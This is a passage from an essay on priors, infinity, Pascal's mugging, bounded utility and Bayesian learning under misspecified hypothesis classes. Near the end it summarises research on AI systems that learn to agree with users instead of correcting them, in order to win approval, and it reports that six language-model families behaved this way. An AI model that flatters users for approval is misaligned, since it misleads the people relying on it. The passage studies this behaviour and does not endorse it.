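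Yudkowsky's reply does less to show that the universal prior is the right one. Demski pointed out that richer priors also dominate every computable forecaster, so dominance is no reason to stop at Solomonoff's. The reply also leaves open whether an agent should be able to believe that a box is an oracle, which was part of what Dai wanted to explain.

Dai tried to find a natural stopping point in a language that contains every truth a computable mind could prove. We could never prove anything outside it, so we would have no reason to extend it. Demski showed that this language has no useful boundary. For every true statement, there is a program that only prints that statement. If each of these programs counts as a mind with one axiom, the language contains every truth that anyone can state.

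### A device that knows every truth

In 2005, Dai found that his set-theoretic prior left out universes containing a device that determines whether any given statement of set theory is true. He argued that such a universe has no finite description in the language of set theory, so the prior gives it zero probability. People would consider the device very unlikely but not impossible.

His example relies on Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own statements. Every formula with a blank for a number can itself be given a number. If the language could define truth, it could express the formula "formula number __ is false when its own number fills its blank". This formula would have a number too, and putting that number in the blank would give a statement that is true if and only if it is false. The language therefore can't define truth or describe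 the complete list of the device's answers.

We could add a word to the language that means "true statement of set theory". The enlarged language could describe the device, but it could not define truth for the new statements that use this word. Repeating the step gives a series of languages, and Tarski's theorem also applies to the language that combines them all.

As with the halting oracle, leaving out the device makes the agent's forecasts only slightly worse. Set theory can define truth for statements with up to any fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". Dai's prior therefore includes the hypothesis that the device is right about every statement up to a given limit. Each higher limit takes a longer description, so the agent's prediction loss grows by a few bits whenever the questions become more complicated. The agent can come to trust the device on any type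 of question asked so far, but never on all questions.

### What counts as a description

Whether something is finitely describable depends on the language used. Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011) illustrate this with the real numbers in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*. If the language can express only that one number is less than another, it can't define any particular number, because shifting every number by the same amount preserves their order. If the language also has addition and multiplication, it can define the algebraic numbers and no others. These are the solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients, and they include √2 but not π. Adding the sine function makes π definable as the smallest positive number whose sine is zero.

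One could also add a symbol that names a chosen number. Hamkins and his co-authors consider this a kind of cheating, like defining π as "the value of the symbol π". Computability is more robust, because every universal machine generates the same set of computable sequences.

There are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many finite strings, so some real numbers must lack definitions if the definitions are programs or are written in any language that describes a fixed set of objects. A popular argument, which Hamkins and colleagues call the "math-tea argument", extends this conclusion to every language, but it fails when definitions may refer to the entire universe of sets.

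To count the definable numbers, we have to match each definition with the number it defines. We can't express this matching in set theory in general, because we could then define truth there too. Hamkins (2022), in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension*, gives a simple example. For any statement S, the description "x has no members, and S" defines the empty set if S is true and nothing if S is false. So if we could express in set theory which descriptions define the empty set, we could also express which statements are true.

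This gap in the argument is real. Hamkins and colleagues show that if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they have models (collections of objects that satisfy the axioms) in which every object has a definition. The proof starts with a model that has a definable ordering of all its sets, then discards every object without a definition. If the original model contains any object that meets a definable condition, the first such object in the ordering has a definition and is kept. The remaining objects therefore satisfy all the same statements, and each definition still picks out the same object.

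This smaller model has only countably many objects when seen from outside. Inside it, the real numbers are still uncountable, because the list that matches them with their definitions is not one of the model's objects. This shows that counting strings isn't enough to prove that some real number lacks a definition in the universe that mathematicians have in mind, but it doesn't show that every real number has one there.

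It also complicates Dai's example. By Tarski's theorem, a record of which statements are true has no definition, so a model where every set has a definition contains no such record. The device's complete list of answers would not exist in that model, so leaving it out would hardly be a flaw in a prior.

Even so, a prior over such a universe can't include everything. Dai's prior needs the very matching that set theory can't express, since it adds the weight of each description to the object described. Defining the prior therefore takes a stronger language. And suppose someone does define a prior over infinite sequences of zeros and ones, in set theory or in any richer language. List the sequences with positive probability from most to least probable, with ties in alphabetical order. Then write a new sequence whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth sequence on the list. (If the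 list is finite, fill the remaining places with zeros and, if the result is already on the list, with ones instead.)

The new sequence can be defined in the same language used to define the prior, but the prior gives it zero probability. This holds even in a universe where every sequence has a definition.

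## What is lost by assuming that the world is finite?

An agent can also rule out a world because of its size, even if the world's rules are simple. If it considers only worlds with at most 10¹⁰⁰ particles, it excludes infinite worlds that a few lines of code can generate. A cap this high barely worsens the agent's predictions, but it can completely change the agent's decisions if the agent cares how many people its actions affect. Having no cap also causes serious problems.

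### Can a prior be open to every size?

Two sets have the same cardinality if someone could pair off their members with none left over. The whole numbers and the even numbers have the same cardinality, because each n pairs with 2n, while the real numbers have a larger one. There is no largest cardinality, since every set has more subsets than members. (Any attempt to pair each member with a subset misses the set of members that do not belong to their own partners.)

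Some philosophers hold that an ideal agent should give probability zero only to what is impossible, a principle they call regularity. Ordinary probability theory violates it. A fair coin could land heads forever, but this has probability zero, like every other endless sequence of tosses. Defenders of regularity therefore use infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. Infinitesimals belong to the hyperreal numbers, which also include all the real numbers.

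In 2007, the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that an endless run of heads has probability zero even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. Let p be the probability that every toss in an endless series of fair tosses lands heads, and q the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. The first toss is independent of the rest, so p = q/2. But the tosses from the second onwards are also an endless series of fair tosses, so it seems that q = p. Then p = p/2, which is true only if p is zero.

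In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, Howson (2016) rejects the step from "also an endless series" to "equally probable". He holds that q is twice p. In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) develop a full theory that satisfies regularity, and connect it with a way of measuring infinite sets on which removing one member always makes a set smaller. The drawback is that two series of tosses can be physically alike and still have different probabilities of landing all heads.

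Pruss (2012; journal version 2013), in *cardinality and bayesian regularity*, found a more general obstacle. Suppose an agent takes its probabilities from a fixed set of values, which may include infinitesimals. If there are more possibilities than values, some possibility must get probability zero. The proof puts the possibilities in some order and considers, for each one, the claim that the truth comes before it. A later possibility's claim covers everything an earlier one's does and at least one possibility more, so if every possibility has positive probability, the later claim must be more probable. No two claims can then share a value, so the agent needs at least as many values as there are possibilities.

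Pruss's example is the series of claims that there are exactly n universes, cut off from one another in space and time, where n can be an infinite cardinality. In *Cardinality Arguments*, Hofweber (2014) describes the objection that hyperreals just push the problem up to higher cardinalities. A defender can rightly answer that we can choose a number system rich enough to cover any given set of possibilities, but this doesn't give us an agent that is open to every size, because no set contains all the cardinalities. Whatever set of values the agent uses, it has to leave out some sizes.

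Infinitesimals would also do little to help an agent learn. Suppose it gives an infinitesimal prior ε to the coin landing heads for ever. After n heads, the probability is 2ⁿε, which is still infinitesimal even if n is a trillion. By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with an infinitesimal prior can rise to a non-infinitesimal probability only if the agent sees something that itself had an infinitesimal probability. Easwaran, in *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, opposes the remedy altogether. An agent does not need a special number to distinguish an endless run of heads from a contradiction, because its list of possible outcomes includes the endless run but not the contradiction.

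### Could anyone have evidence for a larger infinity?

The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem of logic suggests that an agent loses no forecasts by ignoring infinities larger than the countable one. The theorem concerns first-order theories, in which "there is" and "for every" refer to objects but not to sets of objects. If such a theory is written in a countable language and has an uncountable model, it also has a countable one.

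To build the smaller model, we start with any one object from the larger one. In each round, for every true first-order statement that the larger model contains an object related in some way to those already chosen, we add one such object. Each round adds only countably many objects because there are only countably many such statements. After countably many rounds, the collection is still countable and satisfies the same first-order statements as the larger model.

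A physicist might assume that the points on a line correspond to the real numbers, of which there are uncountably many. A line with only the algebraic numbers has countably many points, and no point at π. But the same first-order statements about order, addition and multiplication are true of both lines. Measurement can't distinguish them either, because there are algebraic numbers arbitrarily close to π.

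A second-order theory can rule out the smaller line by requiring every bounded set of points to have a least upper bound. But nobody could check this requirement by observation, since it covers all sets of points, including infinite sets that no one could list. Hypotheses that differ only in whether they meet it make identical forecasts, so an agent that believes in uncountably many points must get that belief from its prior.

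The theorem does not imply that the world is finite, because some theories have only infinite models. One example is the theory that the whole numbers start at zero and that each has a successor no other number shares.

### What a high cap leaves unchanged

An observer inside an endless cellular automaton would have trouble telling that it was endless, because information travels only one cell per tick. A row that stopped 10¹⁰⁰ cells away would look exactly like an endless one for 10¹⁰⁰ ticks. The finite world may have a slightly longer description because its program must specify where the row stops. If that takes 20 more bits, an agent with only the finite version loses at most about 20 bits compared with one that has the endless version.

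In our universe, the speed of light limits what anyone can see or affect. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that the amount of value at stake in any decision is therefore finite, even if space is infinite. They point out that an economy growing at 2% a year would be about 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger after 100,000 years. In that time, people could at best spread through the Milky Way, and its entire mass would make only about 4 × 10⁴⁰ human bodies.

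This is good evidence against infinite stakes, but it depends on current physics. Sandberg and Manheim accept that it is reasonable to give a very small positive probability to laws that allow infinities, but they think we may be able to ignore that possibility when we make decisions. Ignoring it is harder for an agent that multiplies probabilities by values.

### Infinitely many people

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) considers worlds that contain infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad things, each of at least some minimum size. Modern cosmology suggests that our world may well be like this, with infinitely many planets and infinitely many happy and unhappy people. Utilitarians and many others judge an action partly by how it changes the total value in the world. But adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it unchanged, so neither preventing a genocide nor committing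 one would change the total. Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis.

Doubting that the world is infinite doesn't help much, because even a 1% chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite, whatever anyone does.

A natural response is to count only the difference an action makes. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that on many ways of extending utilitarian views to infinite worlds, we can reason as if only the finite part we can affect existed. This seems to handle the ordinary case, in which we can affect only a finite part of the world. But Bostrom objects that we should give some probability to the possibility that current physics is wrong and we can affect infinitely many people, and Tarsney and Wilkinson agree that such cases remain unresolved.

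Bostrom examines a rule under which an agent first maximises the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite bad, and considers finite values only to break ties. This ends the paralysis but leads to fanaticism. If an action raised the chance of an infinite good by one in ten quadrillion, the rule would require that action even if it were certain to destroy a million species like ours.

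Bostrom argues that remote possibilities with infinite stakes cancel out only if they balance exactly. For every god who would reward an action, we can imagine another who would punish it, but if even the faintest hunch makes one god slightly more probable than the other, the infinite stakes still determine the choice.

An agent that gives infinite worlds a probability of zero avoids both paralysis and this kind of fanaticism, but this doesn't guarantee that its expected values are finite.

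### Finite payoffs that add up to infinity

An agent's expected payoff can fail to converge even if its payoff in every world it considers is finite. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that this happens when the agent's prior includes every computable world and its payoffs are computable and unbounded.

The proof uses a variant of the busy beaver numbers. Suppose the hypotheses are numbered and hypothesis n has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. Let B(n) be the largest payoff among the first n hypotheses. No computable function can stay above B(n), so B(n) exceeds 2ⁿ for infinitely many n. For each such n, one of the first n hypotheses has a payoff above 2ⁿ and a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, so it adds at least one unit to the expected payoff. Infinitely many terms are this large, so the sum cannot converge. If losses are also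 unlimited, the agent cannot even say that the total is positive.

The universal predictor's forecasts do not have this problem, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above one. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and cares only about what it perceives. The possible remedies he suggested included using a smaller hypothesis class and limiting utility.

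One way to shrink the hypothesis class is to cap the size of the world. If no world contains more than N lives, an agent can save at most N lives in expectation. But its decisions may then depend on the exact cap. Suppose a scenario takes 1,000 bits to describe, which gives it a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and involves as many lives as the cap allows. With a cap of 10¹⁰⁰, the scenario adds a negligible 10⁻²⁰¹ expected lives. With a cap of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it adds 10⁶⁹⁹, which outweighs everything on Earth. The agent would make the same forecasts under either cap for as long as anyone could check them.

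### Pascal's mugging

In 2007, Yudkowsky illustrated this problem with a story he called Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that a chance of eternal happiness is worth any finite sacrifice. In the story, a stranger says that our world is a simulation and offers to use powers from outside it to save an enormous number of lives in return for five dollars.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, explains why the size of the number matters. If the stranger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, an agent can refuse because the story takes more than 332 bits to describe in full. Its prior probability is then below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the offer is worth less than one expected life. But raising the offer to a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) lives adds very little to the length of the story, because a short program can specify that number. The agent could refuse for the same reason only if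 the description were more than a googol bits long.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another reason to doubt the stranger. In a world of N people, only a few can each decide the fate of all the others. Before seeing any evidence, an agent should therefore put its chance of being one of them at roughly 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and combines it with the usual penalty for complexity. A scenario that takes l bits to describe and lets the agent save N people then has a prior of about 2⁻ˡ/N. Multiplying by N lives leaves 2⁻ˡ, and these weights sum to at most one over all scenarios. The expected number of lives saved therefore converges, with no cap on how large the world can be.

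Suppose the stranger's story takes 100 bits, so the complexity penalty is about 10⁻³⁰, and the offer is to save a googol lives:

| Evidence in favour of the offer | Probability that it is genuine | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| A billion to one | 10⁻¹²¹ | 10⁻²¹ |
| 10³⁰ to one | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 |
| 10¹³⁰ to one | 1/2 | Half a googol |

If the stranger offers a googolplex instead, the probabilities in the first three rows become far smaller, but the expected lives stay the same. The agent's willingness to pay therefore depends on the evidence, not on the size of the number the stranger names. Without the complexity penalty, even an offer with no evidence would be worth one expected life for five dollars, so the agent would pay.

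People can still believe that they live at an important time despite the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that it depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and he thinks that looking around a room on Earth provides enough.

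### Physics that the agent cannot believe

No one could collect enough evidence to overcome a penalty of one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky estimates that in a century a human brain could not receive evidence stronger than 10^(10²⁶) to one, even on extremely generous assumptions. A googolplex is 10^(10¹⁰⁰), so a century of the best possible evidence would hardly change the probability.

He imagines a physicist who finds simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run computers that support a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so if the equations are right, we can affect all of them. An agent with the leverage penalty must conclude that something is wrong, however well the equations fit the data.

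Suppose the agent considers a rival theory that matches the equations on all the data so far, but adds a law that makes the computers impossible. If the extra law takes 1,000 bits to state, the complexity penalty favours the original equations by about 10³⁰¹ to one. The leverage penalty favours the rival by a googolplex to one, so the agent accepts the rival. It will forecast the telescope data correctly, but if engineers started to build the computers, it would expect them to fail. Each time they completed a stage, it would expect the next one to fail.

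The agent's decisions may be much better than its beliefs. It gives the original equations a probability of about 10³⁰¹ divided by a googolplex. Multiplying this by a googolplex people gives about 10³⁰¹ expected lives, so the agent will try very hard to protect that future even though it is almost certain that the future cannot happen. An agent that caps the number of people at a googol would give the equations a probability of exactly zero and ignore that future altogether. If the equations are true, the cap is a much worse mistake than the leverage penalty.

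Hanson's reasoning counts against an agent having great leverage, not against the world being large. The agent could therefore also accept the equations and doubt its place in history. In a world of a googolplex people, some might hallucinate or be simulated with experiences just like an early human's, and they could greatly outnumber the real early humans.

Yudkowsky was uneasy about an agent that pays the stranger while regarding the offer as almost certainly false. If the sky split open to confirm the stranger's story, he thought he would question the prior that had made it seem so improbable. This may be sensible, since an agent with limited computing power can miscalculate its own prior. But it doesn't follow Bayes' rule, and nobody has specified exactly how it should work. He described the whole problem as wide open.

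It also seems wrong to alter a prior just because a calculation about values fails to converge. A prior is supposed to reflect what the world might be like, which doesn't depend on whether our sums are finite. Hanson's point that few people can have great leverage is an independent reason for the penalty, but it doesn't cover every case, such as a stranger who offers one person a googolplex years of happiness. To cover this, Yudkowsky would have to count moments of life instead of people, and it is less obvious why an agent should reason as if it were a random moment.

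### Limiting values instead of beliefs

Bounded utility leaves the agent's beliefs alone and limits how much it can care about any outcome. For example, an agent could value saving n lives at

n / (n + 10¹⁰)

This utility function is close to n/10¹⁰ when n, the number of lives saved, is small. It reaches one half at ten billion lives and never exceeds one. If the stranger's story has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the offer is worth at most 10⁻³⁰, however many lives it involves. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one person is worth more, about 10⁻¹³. The agent can refuse to pay and still believe the dark-energy equations as soon as the data support them. De Blanc's 2007 paper shows that, under the priors he considers, expected utilities for a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

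*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* presents the economist Robert Aumann's argument that people's utilities are bounded, using the example of a long and happy life. If utilities had no limit, then for any chance of winning, however small, there would be a prize so good that a person should give up such a life for that chance. Few people would accept this gamble if the chance of winning were one in a googol.

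The argument is more convincing for an individual's preferences than for ethics. As Bostrom points out, a person can deny wanting heaven infinitely much. But someone who thinks the value of a world is the sum of the values of the lives in it has to accept that enough lives would exceed any bound on value. With the formula above, saving a second quadrillion people is worth only about as much as saving the first 50,000, which is hard to defend if each life matters equally.

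Someone has to choose the figure of ten billion, just as they would a cap. But it is more reasonable for an agent's designers to decide what it should value than how large the universe can be. For an agent that must act, bounded utility therefore seems a better remedy than a cap, although it does not give a utilitarian what they want.

### What larger universes might offer

Earlier writers argued that leaving our universe's resources unused would waste an astronomical amount of value. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) suggested that far more value might depend on our influence over universes much larger than ours. An agent that assumes nothing exists beyond a world of roughly our size might miss that value.

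Such universes might contain computers that simulate our world. We might be able to leave the simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer, or the people running it might let us out from kindness or for company. Even if we aren't in a simulation, beings in a universe with a halting oracle might ask it questions whose answers depend on what we decide. Dai proposed that a superintelligence descended from us should use some of our universe's resources to find out whether any of this is possible and, if so, what to do about it.

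He was unsure whether this was a form of Pascal's mugging, but he was not recommending that anyone pay the stranger. He thought one mistake in a long chain of reasoning might waste more value than our universe could hold, so he wanted our civilisation to become good enough at philosophy to work out the right answer, and he hoped advanced AI could help.

An agent with bounded utility could still fund this research if it thought success likely enough. An agent whose hypotheses are capped near the size of our universe would see no point in it, since none of them contains a larger universe to influence. Designers who want an AI to ignore such schemes for safety might prefer the cap, but the agent could never discover that the cap was a mistake.

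## What does an agent believe when the truth is missing from its hypotheses?

Statisticians call a hypothesis class misspecified if it omits the true world. An agent with such a class must still divide its probability among the hypotheses it has. Much the same mathematics describes how it does this whether the missing world is uncomputable, too large, or a coin with a bias nobody considered.

### The closest hypothesis wins

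Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth. If the true probability of an outcome y is q(y) and the hypothesis gives it h(y), the relative entropy is

D = the sum of q(y) × log(q(y)/h(y)) over all outcomes y

Relative entropy, with logarithms to base two, is the expected extra log loss per observation, in bits, from forecasting with the hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. It is zero only if the two agree, and infinite if the hypothesis gives probability zero to something that can happen. For a fair coin, it is 0.029 bits for the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and 0.322 bits for the hypothesis that it lands heads 20% of the time.

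The closest hypothesis in this sense can differ from the numerically closest one. If a coin lands heads 10% of the time, the hypothesis of 25% (0.10 bits away) is closer than the hypothesis of 1% (0.21 bits away), because a forecast of 1% incurs a large loss whenever the coin lands heads.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior (the agent's probabilities after seeing the evidence) ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. For repeated independent observations, these are the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy. This is because, by the law of large numbers, a hypothesis that loses d bits more per observation than another on average is about nd bits behind after n observations, so the odds against it have grown by a factor of about 2 to the power of nd. Esponda and Pouzo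 (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, prove this exponential rate and cite an extension to observations that depend on one another. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended Berk's result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe, but only under additional conditions.

Omitting the truth does little harm if the class contains hypotheses arbitrarily close to it. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is an uncomputable number. The universal predictor has no hypothesis with exactly that value, but it has computable ones arbitrarily close to it, and by the regret bound, its total loss exceeds that of each one by at most a fixed number of bits. Its average extra loss per toss therefore tends to zero. The omission does more harm when every hypothesis is at least some fixed distance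 from the truth.

### Two wrong coins

Suppose an agent watches a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time or 60% of the time, with equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are

3⁵⁰ × (1/2)⁵⁰ = 1.5⁵⁰

or about 640 million to one. Even an unlucky run of only 45 heads gives odds of about 82,000 to one.

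The agent is now almost certain of a false hypothesis. The same 100 tosses are only weak evidence against it, since a coin that lands heads 60% of the time would produce 50 heads or fewer about 3% of the time. The odds are enormous because 60% fits the tosses much better than 20% does, but they don't measure how well 60% fits on its own.

If we change the hypotheses to 40% and 60%, they are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds are

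1.5^(heads − tails)

The difference between the numbers of heads and tails is a random walk, which almost surely returns to zero infinitely often but wanders ever further away in between. After 10,000 tosses, the difference has a standard deviation of 100. A lead of 100 heads gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one in favour of 60%, and a lead of 100 tails gives the same odds in favour of 40%. In about half of all runs of this length, the final odds favour one hypothesis or the other by more than 7 × 10¹¹ to one.

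This agent never settles on either hypothesis. It becomes almost certain of one, returns to even odds, and later becomes almost certain of the other, and the swings grow larger with more data. Whenever the odds are even, its forecast is exactly right, because the average of 40% and 60% is 50%, but Bayes' rule does not keep the odds even. Over 10,000 tosses, the agent loses about 270 bits more on average than someone who forecasts one half every time.

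Both coin examples show that an agent's confidence in a hypothesis is no sign that its hypothesis class is adequate, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in the class with one another.

### A wrong assumption about noise

Berk's theorem describes what happens eventually, which can take much longer when the truth is missing from the hypotheses. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the only hypotheses are 20% and 80%. After 50 tosses, there is still about a 10% chance that the evidence fails to favour 80%, the closer hypothesis. If the coin really landed heads 80% of the time, that chance would be below one in 10,000.

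Their main experiment shows how much worse this can get in a larger class. An agent learns to predict a number from up to 50 inputs. A fair coin determines whether each case is ordinary or trivial. In an ordinary case, the number is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise. In a trivial case, the inputs and the number are all exactly zero. The agent averages over models that use none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on, so one of its models uses exactly the right four. But all the models wrongly assume that the noise is equally large in every case.

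Over 30 runs, the agent tended to favour models with too many inputs, even though the trivial cases fit the true rule perfectly. For about the first 100 observations, its squared error (the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome) was about three times that of the best model. It also overestimated how accurate its predictions were.

When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the trivial cases, the assumption about noise became correct and the same method worked very well. Raising the number of inputs from 50 to 100 then made almost no difference. With the trivial cases included, the agent took much longer to recover with 100 inputs than with 50. This suggests that it might never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited, though the experiments don't prove this. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved in 2007 that permanent failure is possible in a more artificial problem,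 where the agent always gives most of its weight to bad hypotheses but keeps changing which ones it favours.

This happens because a mixture can make forecasts unlike those of any of its members, as the mixture of 40% and 60% did. In the regression, models that disagree about the effects of the inputs make almost the same prediction when all the inputs are zero. Their averaged forecast therefore covers a narrow range of outcomes in these trivial cases and a wider range in ordinary ones. This imitates the real pattern of noise, which no single model in the class can do.

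The mixture can therefore have a lower log loss than the best single model, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. Bayes' rule favors low log loss, so the agent keeps its weight spread over complicated models even though their average predicts the outcome badly. Any single model in this class with close to the best possible log loss also has close to the best possible squared error, but this doesn't hold for mixtures.

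Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their example is "evilly chosen", and they leave open how often real data cause the same problem. The problem was milder but still present when the trivial cases were only close to zero. Giving the data less weight in Bayes' rule largely removed it. The regret bound still holds here, but the experiment shows that the bound offers little assurance to an agent that needs something other than low log loss.

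### When every mixture fails

The regret bound covers only countable classes. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, constructs an uncountable class for which some predictor does about as well as the best member on any data, but every Bayesian mixture over the class falls increasingly far behind.

He starts with a biased coin that produces a 1 a third of the time and a 0 otherwise, and considers all the infinite sequences in which the share of 1s approaches one third at a typical rate. He gives each sequence its own predictor. As long as the data match the sequence, the predictor assigns the coin's probabilities to the next symbol. After the first mismatch, it predicts with certainty that every later symbol will be a 2.

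On its own sequence, each predictor loses about 0.92 bits per digit. Ignoring the class and always forecasting a 1 with probability one third would give the same loss on every one of these sequences. Ryabko's good predictor gives this simple forecast a third of its weight, so its total loss on these sequences is at most 1.6 bits more than the simple forecast's. It splits the remaining weight equally between a forecast that assigns equal probability to 0, 1 and 2 and one that predicts the data will turn into an endless run of 2s.

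A mixture over the class does much worse. After n digits, the only predictors that still count are those whose sequences begin with those digits. There are so many typical sequences of n digits that, whatever the prior, these surviving predictors had on average no more than about 2^(−0.92n) of the initial weight. The mixture loses 0.92 bits per digit because the survivors forecast like the biased coin, and another 0.92 because they started with so little weight. The total of 1.84 bits is worse than the 1.58 bits lost by giving 0, 1 and 2 equal probabilities.

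This can't happen when the truth is in the class. In *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009), Ryabko proved that, for any class, if some predictor's average error tends to zero whichever member generates the data, then the same is true of some Bayesian mixture of countably many members. He later extended this result to data from outside the class, as long as some member's error on those data tends to zero.

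Ryabko's example counts against the idea that an agent can always make up for a missing hypothesis by averaging the ones it has, because sometimes a simple, good predictor is not any average of those hypotheses. The example doesn't apply to the universal predictor, whose class is countable.

### Actions that produce their own evidence

An agent that acts also affects which data it receives. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe a stable state for such an agent, which they name after Berk and the game theorist John Nash. It has two conditions:

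- The agent's actions are the best ones according to its beliefs.
- The agent believes only hypotheses that are as close as any in its class to the truth, measured by relative entropy on the data that those actions produce.

They prove that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into a state of this kind. The state can be bad, because the agent's actions may keep producing data that support the beliefs that led to them.

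One of their examples adapts a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, then watches a second performance. The feedback actually has no effect. Both performances are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, so a very good first performance is usually followed by a worse one, and a very bad one by a better one. This is called regression to the mean, and none of the instructor's hypotheses allows for it. In each, the second performance equals the first, plus some fixed effect of praise or criticism, plus noise.

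Suppose the instructor starts by praising every performance above zero and criticising the rest. Performances then fall by an average of 0.80 after praise and rise by 0.80 after criticism. The instructor concludes that criticism is better than praise by 1.60 points.

Criticising a good performance damages the instructor's reputation. Suppose the damage is 1.81 times the performance's distance above zero. An advantage of 1.60 then makes it seem worthwhile to criticise any performance below 1.60/1.81, or about 0.88. This new policy produces new data, from which the advantage of criticism looks even larger, so the threshold rises to about 0.97 and eventually settles at 1.00:

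| Threshold for praise | Average change after criticism | Average change after praise | Apparent advantage of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | −0.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.88 | +0.33 | −1.43 | 1.76 |
| 1.00 | +0.29 | −1.53 | 1.81 |

At the end, the instructor criticises 84% of performances, including many good ones. The estimated effects match the averages in the data exactly, and further teaching will not change them. If the reputational damage is small enough, the instructor never praises anyone.

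### Agents that get stuck and agents that never settle

Other wrong models keep the agent switching between actions. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist chooses between a price of 2, at which it sells 34 units on average, and a price of 10, at which it sells 2. The lower price brings in 68 and the higher one 20. The monopolist's hypotheses all understate how quickly sales fall as the price rises. After charging 2 for long enough, it expects to sell 10 units at the higher price and earn 100, so it switches. After enough disappointing sales at 10, it switches back, and it never settles on either price. If the proportion of the time it charges each price converges, it will charge 10, the worse price, one time in 36.

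Three researchers at Brown University, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out when each kind of behaviour occurs for an agent with two actions and two hypotheses. In each round, their agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. This method, called Thompson sampling, makes the agent try different actions as long as it is uncertain. When the hypotheses recommend different actions, there are three possibilities:

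| What the data favour | What happens |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis that recommended the action | The agent settles on one hypothesis, and chance decides which |
| The same hypothesis after either action | The agent settles on that hypothesis |
| The hypothesis that did not recommend the action | The agent switches between the two forever |

In the last case, the agent keeps choosing the worse action some fixed share of the time, so its total loss grows in proportion to time. In the other cases, its loss grows the same way if it settles on a hypothesis that recommends the worse action. Random experimentation therefore does not reliably prevent this loss when the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses. With more hypotheses, endless switching among all of them is expected to be rarer, and agents are expected to settle on one hypothesis or a small group.

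*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) gives a method for approximating these stable states when each action also changes the agent's later circumstances. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines which wrong models would persist if agents that earned more became more common. Agents with the correct model need not become more common, because a model that fits the data better can still lead to a less profitable action.

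*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI systems that agree with users too readily. In its simplest model, the system can agree with a user or give an honest correction, and its goal is user approval. In each of the system's hypotheses, users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honest correction with probability 1 − θ.

Suppose users in fact approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 80% of the time. A system that always agrees will learn that θ is 0.6, expect only 40% approval for honesty, and keep agreeing. A system that is always honest will learn that θ is 0.2 and stay honest. Each system's observations fit its estimate, even though honesty wins more approval. Xu and colleagues report that six families of language models behaved as the theory predicts, but this does not show that those models represent approval in such a simple way.

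### Warning signs and what they miss

An agent that is certain its hypothesis class contains the truth has no reason, given its own probabilities, to check whether the class is adequate. Its designers would have to build in such checks, and several are available.

The simplest check is calibration, which means comparing forecasts with frequencies. An agent that has settled on a 60% chance of heads for a fair coin expects about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, give or take 15, and will see about 500. It can also compare its actual log loss, 1.03 bits per toss, with the 0.97 it expected. That difference is small but becomes unmistakable over thousands of tosses.

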